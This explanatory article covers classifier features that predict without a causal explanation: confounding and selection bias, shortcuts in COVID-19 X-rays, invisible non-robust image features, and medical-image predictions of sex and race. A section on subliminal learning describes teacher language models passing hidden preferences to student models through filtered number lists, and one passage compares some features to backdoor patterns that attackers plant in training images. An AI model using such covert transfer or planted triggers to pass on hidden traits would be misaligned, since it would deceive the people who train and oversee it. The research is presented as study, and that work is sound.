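# Features that predict a category without a causal explanation, and how people can understand them

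## What does it mean for a feature to predict without a causal explanation?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers now use rules derived from large collections of past cases instead of rules written by programmers. Some of these rules rely on an unexplained predictive feature, which is a property that predicts the category in new cases although nobody has an accepted causal explanation of why. For example, insurers use a driver's credit history to predict car accidents, and a program can work out a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina.

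People easily confuse the question of why the program gave its answer with the question of why such a feature and the category occur together in the world. Someone can answer the first question completely without learning anything new about the world.

### From examples to a tested classifier

A feature is any measurable property of an input that a classifier can use, whether or not people have a word for it. It may be a column in a spreadsheet, such as age, or a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives an example in which a temperature of 15, a humidity of 47 and a pressure of 998 are the features, and the school test score that went with them, "Good", is the label. Features and label together make a labelled example, and training data consists of many such examples.

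Training is a search for rules that reproduce the labels. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a procedure that takes many pairs of inputs and outputs and returns a model, which can then predict the output for a new input. The procedure can use any property that correlates with the label in the training data, and it doesn't require a reason for the correlation. The finished model therefore contains information about which inputs correlate with which labels, but not about why.

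A classifier could label all its training data correctly by memorising it, so developers measure its performance on held-out test data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A classifier with 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%. But many classifiers produce a score, and their accuracy depends on the cut-off a person chooses for counting that score as a yes. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't require a cut-off. Google's lesson *Classification* defines it as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Given one spam message and one legitimate message, a spam filter with an AUC of 1 always gives the spam the higher score. A filter with an AUC of 0.5 does so half the time, the same as guessing at random.

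### One table, five histories

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 cases, half of them in some category and half outside it, and checks each for a feature.

| | Feature present | Feature absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the category | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not in the category | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Of the 450 cases with the feature, 400 (about 89%) belong to the category, compared with 100 (18%) of the 550 cases without it. A rule that answers yes only when the feature is present gets 850 of the 1,000 cases right (400 + 450), for an accuracy of 85%. The AUC is also 0.85. If we draw one case from the category and one from outside it, 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) only the case in the category has the feature, and 26% of the time the two cases tie. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

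The 89% depends on half the population belonging to the category. If only 1% of a population of 10,000 belongs, 80 of the 100 members have the feature, but so do 990 of the 9,900 other people. A person with the feature then has a 7.5% chance (80/1,070) of belonging to the category. The AUC stays at 0.85 because it always compares one member with one nonmember, however rare members are. A rule can therefore have a high AUC and still usually be wrong when it answers yes.

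At least five situations can produce the table. The examples below all use lung cancer as the category and the same invented counts, but each uses a different feature.

If the feature is smoking, it causes the category. Most people have this causal relationship in mind when they see such a table.

A feature can predict a category because the category causes it, as when tumours raise the level of some substance in the blood. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) mentions this kind of case, in which a study measures a blood value after cancer has altered it.

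Another example from the same paper is a feature that consists of carrying a box of matches in one's pocket. Neither carrying matches nor having cancer causes the other. Smoking leads to both, which makes it a confounder, a third factor that influences both the feature and the category and so makes them go together. Suppose 480 of the 500 patients and 60 of the 500 other people smoke, five in six smokers carry matches, and nobody else does. Then 400 patients and 50 other people carry matches, as in the table. Within the group of smokers, the link disappears. Of the 450 smokers with matches, 400 have cancer, and of the 90 without, 80 do, which is 89% in both cases.

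Fourth, a feature can predict a category because of how researchers gathered the cases. For example, lung cancer might be equally common in the north and south of a country, but a researcher might recruit most of the patients at a northern hospital and most of the healthy people from a southern register of volunteers. A northern telephone code could then turn up in 400 of the 500 patients and 50 of the 500 healthy people, even though it doesn't predict cancer in the country as a whole. Epidemiologists call this selection bias, and it can be much harder to spot than in this example. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of whether taking oestrogen after the menopause affects the risk of a heart attack, in which the investigators picked their comparison group preferentially from women with a hip fracture. Oestrogen protects against hip fractures, so the comparison group contained unusually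 few women who took it. Women with heart attacks would therefore seem to take more oestrogen than other women even if it had no effect on the heart.

Finally, the match may be luck. This is very unlikely with 1,000 cases and a single feature chosen in advance, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about three percentage points between the two rows, and here the gap is 70. Luck is a more plausible explanation when there are few cases or many features to choose from. Suppose there are 20 cases, ten in the category and ten outside it, and 10,000 irrelevant features, each present in nine of the 20. By luck alone, about 27 of those features will be present in at least eight of the ten cases in the category and at most one of the ten outside it. Their match with the category is at least as strong as the one in the table, and a program that searches all 10,000 features will find them.

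A held-out test is good at exposing that last situation. On fresh cases, the 27 lucky features would show no gap on average. (The test protects less well if developers repeatedly use the same test data to choose among many candidates, because they may choose one that did well on that data by luck.) The general reason, according to Hernán and colleagues, is that chance associations shrink as the sample grows, whereas associations that come from cause, common cause or selection stay the same size. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts direct causation, reverse causation, confounding and selection bias as sources of real associations in the data, even when they complicate a causal interpretation.

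So a held-out test cannot distinguish smoking from the blood substance, the matches or even the telephone code. Developers usually make the test data by splitting one collection at random, so whatever affected the collection affects both the training and test data. The held-out patients also come mostly from the northern hospital, so the telephone code will again classify about 85% of cases correctly. Lipton gives a simpler example: if basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs, a classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will do well on held-out photographs from the same set. If a researcher gathered new cases differently, say from a single register covering the whole country, the telephone code would fail, but the matches would still work as long as smokers there carried them at the same rate.

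An unexplained predictive feature is one whose success has no known cause. Once chance has been ruled out, some combination of causes and selection produced the association, but people don't know which combination it was or, usually, the steps within it.

### Explaining the model and explaining the pattern

Anyone can read the one-line rule about the feature, apply it by hand and predict its output. The rule explains the model, because it shows which features led the classifier to its output and how. It doesn't explain the pattern, because it doesn't show why the feature goes with the category in the world. The rule's logic would be the same if the feature were smoking instead of matches.

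The same holds for rules that took more work to fit. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, follow an imaginary researcher, Laura, through real data on students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. Her model predicts a student's mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

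A student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. We can see the whole equation, but we can't tell from it whether skill with language helps students read mathematical problems, diligence or a well-educated family raises both grades, or something else explains the relationship.

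Laura then trains a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations, on all the information available about the students. The average squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but the model is harder to interpret because its thousands of internal numbers do not stand for anything in a school. Freiesleben and colleagues show that she can still learn from the network by analyzing it as a whole. By averaging its predictions over students with similar Portuguese grades, she can estimate how the expected mathematics grade varies with the Portuguese grade and add error bars to the estimate. The error bars are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where she has little data. She learns about the students as well as the network this way, but the relationship she finds is still an association.

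Inspecting the model more closely would not help the researcher, for a mathematical reason. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that, for the usual ways of scoring errors, the best possible predictor depends only on P(Y | X), the probability of each category Y given the features X. In the lung cancer example, that amounts to two numbers, 89% with the feature and 18% without it. Smoking, the blood substance, the matches and the telephone code all yield the same two numbers in the researcher's collection. A classifier that has learned them perfectly is therefore identical in all four cases, so inspecting it cannot reveal which case it came from. The researcher would need to work that out from knowledge of how she gathered the data, from experiments, or from an understanding of tumours and tobacco.

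People can be misled when they take an explanation of the model for an explanation of the pattern itself. One popular way to explain a prediction is to change one thing about the input, producing a "counterfactual", and see whether the output changes. If the matches are removed from the record of a person who carries them, the predicted probability of cancer drops from 89% to 18%. This correctly describes the classifier, but throwing away the matches would not lower the person's risk of cancer. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data, which may not match the real causes, so they can lead people to recommend changes that have no effect. Afroogh and colleagues write that explanation methods by default explain "the model, not the world", and that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage users to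 forget this.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that people should know whether they are auditing a model or trying to learn from it, not that either activity is a mistake. Auditors treat a model with suspicion and check it against facts or standards they already have. Scientists who hope to learn something new from a model have to trust it to some extent, but should do so only after several rounds of auditing. Auditing is difficult when a predictive feature is unexplained, because there is little established knowledge about the feature to check the model against.

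### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Complaints that a model "makes no sense" may refer to either of two difficulties, which Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that a person cannot work through them mentally to find what a given input would produce. This gets harder as the number of variables grows, and when the output jumps suddenly or goes up and down while an input rises steadily. A model is nonintuitive when people cannot make sense of the relationships on which its rules rest, even if they can read the rules.

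Their example of a nonintuitive rule comes from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw an age of "the impossible-to-understand reason", in which marketers will know which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they most often eat for breakfast. The rule could be as simple as showing sandal ads to people who mostly eat bananas. It needs no decoding and involves no trade secret, but readers are as puzzled after seeing it as they were before.

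A real credit-scoring system, which Winnie Taylor described in 1980 and Selbst and Barocas quote, shows how both difficulties can occur in one model. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half received 30, and those who had stayed between a year and a half and nearly three and a half years received 27. After the first six months, no applicant received 39 points again before seven and a half years at the same address. A model that adds up enough scales like this becomes inscrutable. This single scale is easy to read, but it is still hard to see why somebody who moved in last month should be a better risk than somebody who has stayed for three years.

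Selbst and Barocas chose the word "nonintuitive" to describe something about which intuitive reasoning is not possible at all. To them, "unintuitive" suggests a result that people would not expect but would grasp easily once someone explained it, and "counterintuitive" suggests the opposite of what people expect. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on records of pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death. This is counterintuitive because doctors know that asthma affects breathing and expect it to make pneumonia worse. The conflict led the researchers to look for a reason. (People with asthma watched their breathing and came to hospital earlier, where they received faster and more focused treatment.) Selbst and Barocas then ask what would have happened if the model had instead relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer. Doctors would have had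 no expectation to compare the finding with, so they could not have dismissed it as an error in the data or come up with a story to explain it.

Inscrutable and nonintuitive models call for different remedies. An inscrutable model needs to be explained through a sensible description of its rules. With a nonintuitive model, people want to know why the rules are what they are, and a clearer description will not tell them. Simplifying a model can even reveal that its rules are puzzling, as it would if a large network turned out to depend mainly on breakfast fruit. Restricting a model to causes does not guarantee that it will make sense to people either. Selbst and Barocas note that causal relationships established by careful experiment can be as elaborate and unexpected as any pattern a program finds in old records.

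People can easily supply a missing explanation, but it may be wrong. The legal scholar Pauline Kim cites a study in which employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim thought that the relationship was either explained by some unobserved variable or entirely coincidental, and proposed treating it as meaningful only if people could tell a plausible story about it. The chief analytics officer of the company involved in the study said that installing a browser marks out an informed consumer who makes active choices. The officer may be right, but we can test whether the relationship is a coincidence without any explanation, by checking whether it holds for a new group of employees. If it did, browser choice would be a real predictor even if nobody could say why, and the officer's story would still be a guess about the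 cause.

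## Why do classifiers learn features that people would not choose?

Training selects features for how well they predict the label, regardless of whether people would recognise them or could say why they go with the category. A program that searches old staff records can therefore pick out a feature such as which web browser an applicant uses, which few recruiters would think to ask about. Some of these features are printed letters on X-rays, which anyone can see once somebody points them out. Others are patterns in photographs that stay invisible even to people who know they are there.

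### How training selects a feature

A neural network starts with random internal numbers, called weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled examples through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and computes the loss, a number that grows with the errors. For each weight, it then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of rounds, the network responds strongly to properties that helped lower the loss and weakly to the rest.

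Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write out a very simple version. Their classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses one category if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The loss is

loss = −E[ y · (b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label, +1 for one category and −1 for the other. Each f(x) is the value of a feature for that input, each w is the weight on that feature, b is a constant, and E is the average over all cases. If the program raises w₁ slightly, the loss falls at a rate of E[y · f₁(x)], the average product of the label and the feature. The feature's weight depends only on this average, which is large when the feature tends to be high in one category and low in the other.

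In the lung cancer table from the previous section, smoking and the telephone code each agree with the label in 850 cases and disagree in 150, so the average product of label and feature is about 0.70 for both. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) makes the general point that minimising error on data from a single environment does not separate causal features from accidental ones.

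The losses that developers use in practice fall only slightly when a classifier improves answers that are already right. If one feature classifies nearly every case correctly, a second feature that classifies the same cases correctly gains little weight. An easy accidental feature can therefore keep the classifier from learning a harder one that people would prefer.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

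A shortcut is a feature that predicts the category in the training data but fails when conditions change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the training data had led the networks to learn shortcuts. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so the groups had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as how technicians positioned patients or marked the images, matched the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

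The three researchers rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative images came from a set of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The researchers also built a second dataset, which they expected to be cleaner, from collections of 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested each network on held-out X-rays from its own dataset and on X-rays from the other one.

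The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from their own dataset, but those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first dataset, which surprised the researchers. The Spanish data came from one region, but the negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

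DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. It also occurred with simpler networks, so complexity did not cause it. The Spanish patients were diagnosed by a laboratory test rather than an X-ray, so they might have had less visible disease, but the drop persisted when the researchers counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then altered images by hand to find out what the networks were using. X-rays usually carry a letter marking the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a check, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds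 for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much. Shoulder position also affected the predictions, because shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the odds about 700-fold.

The networks could probably detect some real disease as well. When the researchers trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the side markers and the image borders.

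Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays even at hospitals that supplied no training data. If the disease were more common in one sex at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that relied on sex would do better than chance at both. They therefore estimated that less than half of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. DeGrave gave the Allen School a similar example, in which a network classifies a patient as elderly and predicts a higher risk as a result. He said that such a shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that a physician would not expect it and could not see it.

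Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, a classifier can use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither was a shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

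### Features too faint to see

Once someone notices a side marker, it is easy to work out how it came to be associated with the diagnosis. Researchers became aware of a stranger kind of feature through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference, although the classifier's output changes. A photograph still looks like a dog, but the network now labels it "cat". Many researchers treated such errors as malfunctions caused by chance fluctuations in the training data or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alterations often change features that predict the category in ordinary photographs.

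They call a feature ρ-useful (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if

E₍x,y₎∼D [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

The symbols x, y and f mean the same as before. D is the distribution that the images and their labels come from, so E is now the average over cases drawn from D. The researchers shift and scale each feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it seem ten times as useful. The condition requires the average product of label and feature to be at least ρ, so a feature that meets it for a larger ρ is a better predictor.

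A feature is γ-robustly useful (γ is gamma) if

E₍x,y₎∼D [ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

Here δ is a change to the image, and Δ(x) is the set of changes that an adversary may make to image x, usually those too small for people to notice. The infimum, written "inf", is the lowest value that these changes can produce. The feature must still agree with the label on average when the adversary chooses the most damaging change for each image. A non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second even if γ is zero.

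A feature can be very informative and still be easy to reverse. Suppose a set of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, shows dogs and cats. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255. Every photograph of a dog contains the same speckle pattern, which makes some values one step brighter and the others one step darker, and every photograph of a cat contains the reverse pattern. The values also vary randomly and independently by about 50 steps from one photograph to the next. Someone who guessed from a single value would be right 51% of the time. A classifier that combined all 3,072 values would be right about 87% of the time, because most of the random variation would cancel out. The average product of label and feature would be about 0.74. An adversary who moved every value two steps against the pattern, a change too small for anyone to see, would turn the dog's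 speckle into the cat's, and the average product would become −0.74.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random, calculated a tiny alteration that made the classifier choose that class, and labeled the altered image with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set were wrong.

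They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. They did the same with ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, which they had reduced to nine classes.

| Images used for training | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
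| Images altered towards a random class, with that class as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Images altered towards a fixed other class, with that class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| None (guessing) | 10% | 11% |

The new classifier scored 63.3% even though it had no useful visible information to learn from. Images with the label "cat" showed dogs, ships and everything else in about equal numbers, but all had been invisibly altered towards "cat". If the alterations had been only a quirk of the first classifier, the new classifier would have learned to detect something absent from ordinary photographs and scored about 10%. Its much higher score means that the faint patterns also occur in unaltered photographs of cats, including ones that neither classifier had seen in training.

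One weakness of this test is that the alterations might also change visible features very slightly, and the new classifier might learn from those changes. The third row of the table shows a version that addresses this problem. The researchers altered every image of a class towards the same other class, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat". The visible features then predicted the new labels perfectly, but a classifier that relied on them would call ordinary dogs cats and score below chance on the test. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it had learned the invisible features even though it could easily have learned the visible ones instead.

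The researchers also trained five network designs on this last set of images. The designs that learned the most from it made the most errors on adversarial examples calculated for the original network. This makes sense if separate networks learn many of the same faint features from photographs.

Medical images contain such features too. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random relabelling with five sets of small medical images. The new classifiers reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (guessing would give 50%). The researchers then discouraged networks from using non-robust features through adversarial training, which adds altered images and penalises a network for changing its answer on them. Accuracy on the tissue slides fell from 89% to 76%, so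 the invisible features had improved accuracy beyond what the network could achieve with visible ones. However, networks that used the invisible features usually performed much worse under blur, noise and other changes in image quality.

### Objections to non-robust features

Some non-robust features may be easier for people to understand than they seem. A network might respond to a tiny part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and a small alteration could disturb that part without changing how the whole animal looks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call such features entangled with robust ones. To test this idea, they ran classifiers trained on relabelled images, as above, on artificial images in which only robust features predicted the class. They made an artificial version of each original image by adjusting an unrelated photograph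 until an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original.

A classifier that had learned only unrelated speckles should do no better than chance on these images. In the stricter version with fixed new labels, the classifiers scored 22% to 24% on the nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The same classifiers scored 38% and 22% respectively on ordinary photographs, so entanglement accounts for some of their accuracy but perhaps not all of it. Springer and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because in this version the visible features push the classifier towards wrong answers. Where entanglement does occur, it partly explains why a feature predicts the category "dog", because the feature is part of a dog.

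Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They made sets of images that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained some networks on these images with labels, and others by methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden patches of an image or removing added noise. They then put a simple classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

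On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features gave 65% of the accuracy of complete images when the network learned from labels, but only 14% when it learned by removing noise. Robust features gave 88% and 86%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compare them to a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images to make the network give a certain answer.

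The results show that non-robust features are poor material for learning about images in general. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the researchers extracted them from a classifier that had learned from labels, and a network can remove noise well without using a faint speckle that separates cats from dogs. The comparison with a planted pattern is less convincing. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary photographs with no planted pattern, and the faint features still predicted the labels, which is all that "useful" meant for classification.

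A third objection concerns adversarial examples that use no feature of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these adversarial bugs and identify them by training four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the copies' answers, the alteration probably uses a feature that all the networks learned from the data. If the copies' outputs barely change, the alteration exploits a flaw specific to the original network.

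Small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes affect the two kinds of adversarial example differently. After these changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples were still misclassified, but 86% of those designed not to affect other networks were classified correctly again. Bugs made up a sizeable share of adversarial examples when the adversarial alterations were very weak, while stronger alterations mostly used real features of the data. Earlier work had shown that a classifier trained on bug-type adversarial examples, with their new labels, does not learn to classify ordinary photographs.

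So adversarial examples have more than one source, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for in a footnote. Their central finding has held up. Ordinary photographs contain patterns that people cannot see and that predict the category in new photographs. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the relabelling result. Researchers have not settled how many of these patterns are fragments of visible things and how many have no such explanation. The patterns are useful only on average. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which non-robust features mislead standard networks, while adversarially trained networks do better.

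### Does the pattern belong to the data or to the model?

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a phenomenon in language models that looks similar at first, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) explain the usual set-up in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model but never receives the instruction about owls. When they later ask for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

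A simpler experiment by Cloud and colleagues, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits, makes it easier to see how this can happen. In the version that *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes, the network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that stand for nothing. The researchers train a teacher on real digits, using only the ten digit outputs. They then train a student with the same starting weights to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on random noise. The student gains some ability to recognise digits even though, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) stresses, it never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

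The shared starting point makes this possible. Let d be the change that training on digits made to the teacher's weights. For a given noise image, d shifts the auxiliary outputs by roughly Jd, where J is a table of how sensitive each auxiliary output is to each weight. The student has the same starting weights and so the same J. A small training step that brings its auxiliary outputs closer to the teacher's changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of this step with d is a positive multiple of the squared length ‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change and usually points partly towards it. The student therefore moves towards weights that recognise digits, even though its training images are noise. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the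 argument no longer applies.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a similar account for language models. A teacher's preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it produces, through connections unrelated to the meaning of "owl". A student can learn the preference from those numbers only if it has the same connections. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found this kind of dependence when a teacher that had learned to count letters passed on some of that ability through unrelated answers. In one set-up, a student from the same base model reached 60% accuracy, about 32 percentage points more than the base model. A student from a different base model stayed at 9.5%, about where it had started, although it reached 81% when the researchers trained it directly on counting letters.

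A student model can also pick up a teacher's preference when the two don't share a starting point, but the effect is much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small language models on number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model (a family of openly available models), 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any student in a comparison group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% of students did so, far more than chance would produce, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points.

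Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that matched only those frequencies, students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference in the Pythia models, and 5% to 36% as much in another family, OLMo. Anyone could count those frequencies without access to the teacher. But earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect in larger models, so the order of the numbers or their match with the prompt seems to matter more there.

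The training method also affects how much a student picks up. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, because they found no effect when they retrained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found that full retraining can also transfer the preference, but needs far more data. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully retrained student with the same starting weights did so 3% of the time.

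We can therefore ask of any such pattern whether models with other starting points learn it from the same data. New networks of several designs learned the non-robust features in photographs and used them to classify ordinary images. Other models do not learn adversarial bugs in this way. They learn the hidden signal in number lists only weakly, so that signal depends largely on the pairing of a particular teacher with a particular student. The teacher's preference influenced the numbers, so they contain information about the teacher but none about owls, whereas the faint patterns in photographs predict which animal or object was photographed.

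A pattern that passes the test may still be an accident of how people gathered the data. In the X-rays that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee assembled, the side markers correlated with the diagnosis, so networks with any starting weights could learn them.

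## What do medical images reveal that experts cannot see?

Two discoveries in medical images have been much harder to explain than the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray or a CT scan (X-ray images that show the body in slices). Specialists who had worked with such images for decades did not know either was possible.

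### Sex in photographs of the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels that branch out from the disc, and the fovea (a small pit that provides the sharpest vision). Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s but knew of no clear difference between men's and women's.

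Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict sex and other risk factors for heart disease. The training photographs came from 48,101 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and 236,234 patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on photographs of 12,026 other volunteers and 999 other patients.

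The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups, even though about 90% of the UK Biobank volunteers were white and most did not have diabetes, while most EyePACS patients were Hispanic and had diabetes. However, the training data included photographs from both sources, so the test does not show how well the network would do on photographs from other sources.

The researchers predicted some traits less well. Their estimates of age in the UK Biobank group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years from always guessing the average age. Their estimates of body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) were barely better than guessing the average.

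To find out which parts of the retina mattered, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce heat maps of the regions that most influenced a prediction. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each trait without knowing the trait. They agreed that the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases, blood vessels in 71% and nothing specific in 50%. The maps don't show how the optic disc differs between men and women, and they came from weaker networks than the ones that reached 0.97.

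In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) repeated the prediction without writing any code. They gave 173,819 photographs of 84,743 UK Biobank volunteers to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. On photographs of 728 other volunteers, the AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy was 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where always answering "female" would have been right 54% of the time.

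Nearly all of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea. The network was right for 85.4% of the 144 photographs without foveal disease, but only 69.4% of the 108 with it. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the fovea is important for the prediction. Age does not explain the gap, because it had no measurable effect on accuracy. Men and women were also equally likely to have foveal disease. Poor image quality is probably not the whole explanation either, because the network was still right for 77.0% of 714 UK Biobank photographs that the researchers had set aside as too poor to assess.

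The evidence for the fovea is indirect. UK Biobank volunteers are mostly healthy, so the network's training images included few damaged retinas. The damage may therefore have disrupted its predictions without hiding any sign of sex. Foveal disease may also come with changes elsewhere in the eye. Because 69.4% is well above 54%, some of the information must lie outside the fovea or survive the damage.

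People can describe part of the difference. Korot and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues, who measured features such as the angles of blood vessels in 111 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.78. People have since learned to see some of the difference.

The discovery was a surprise in 2017, but researchers now deliberately search scans for unnoticed information. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes Percival, a model trained on roughly 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients. It detects traces of conditions such as chronic kidney disease and irregular heartbeat in scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Clinics do not yet use Percival.

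### Race in X-rays and CT scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used patients' self-reported race in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They treated race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one, so there was no obvious reason to expect a sign of it in an X-ray. Radiologists do no better than chance at recognizing a patient's race from such images, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

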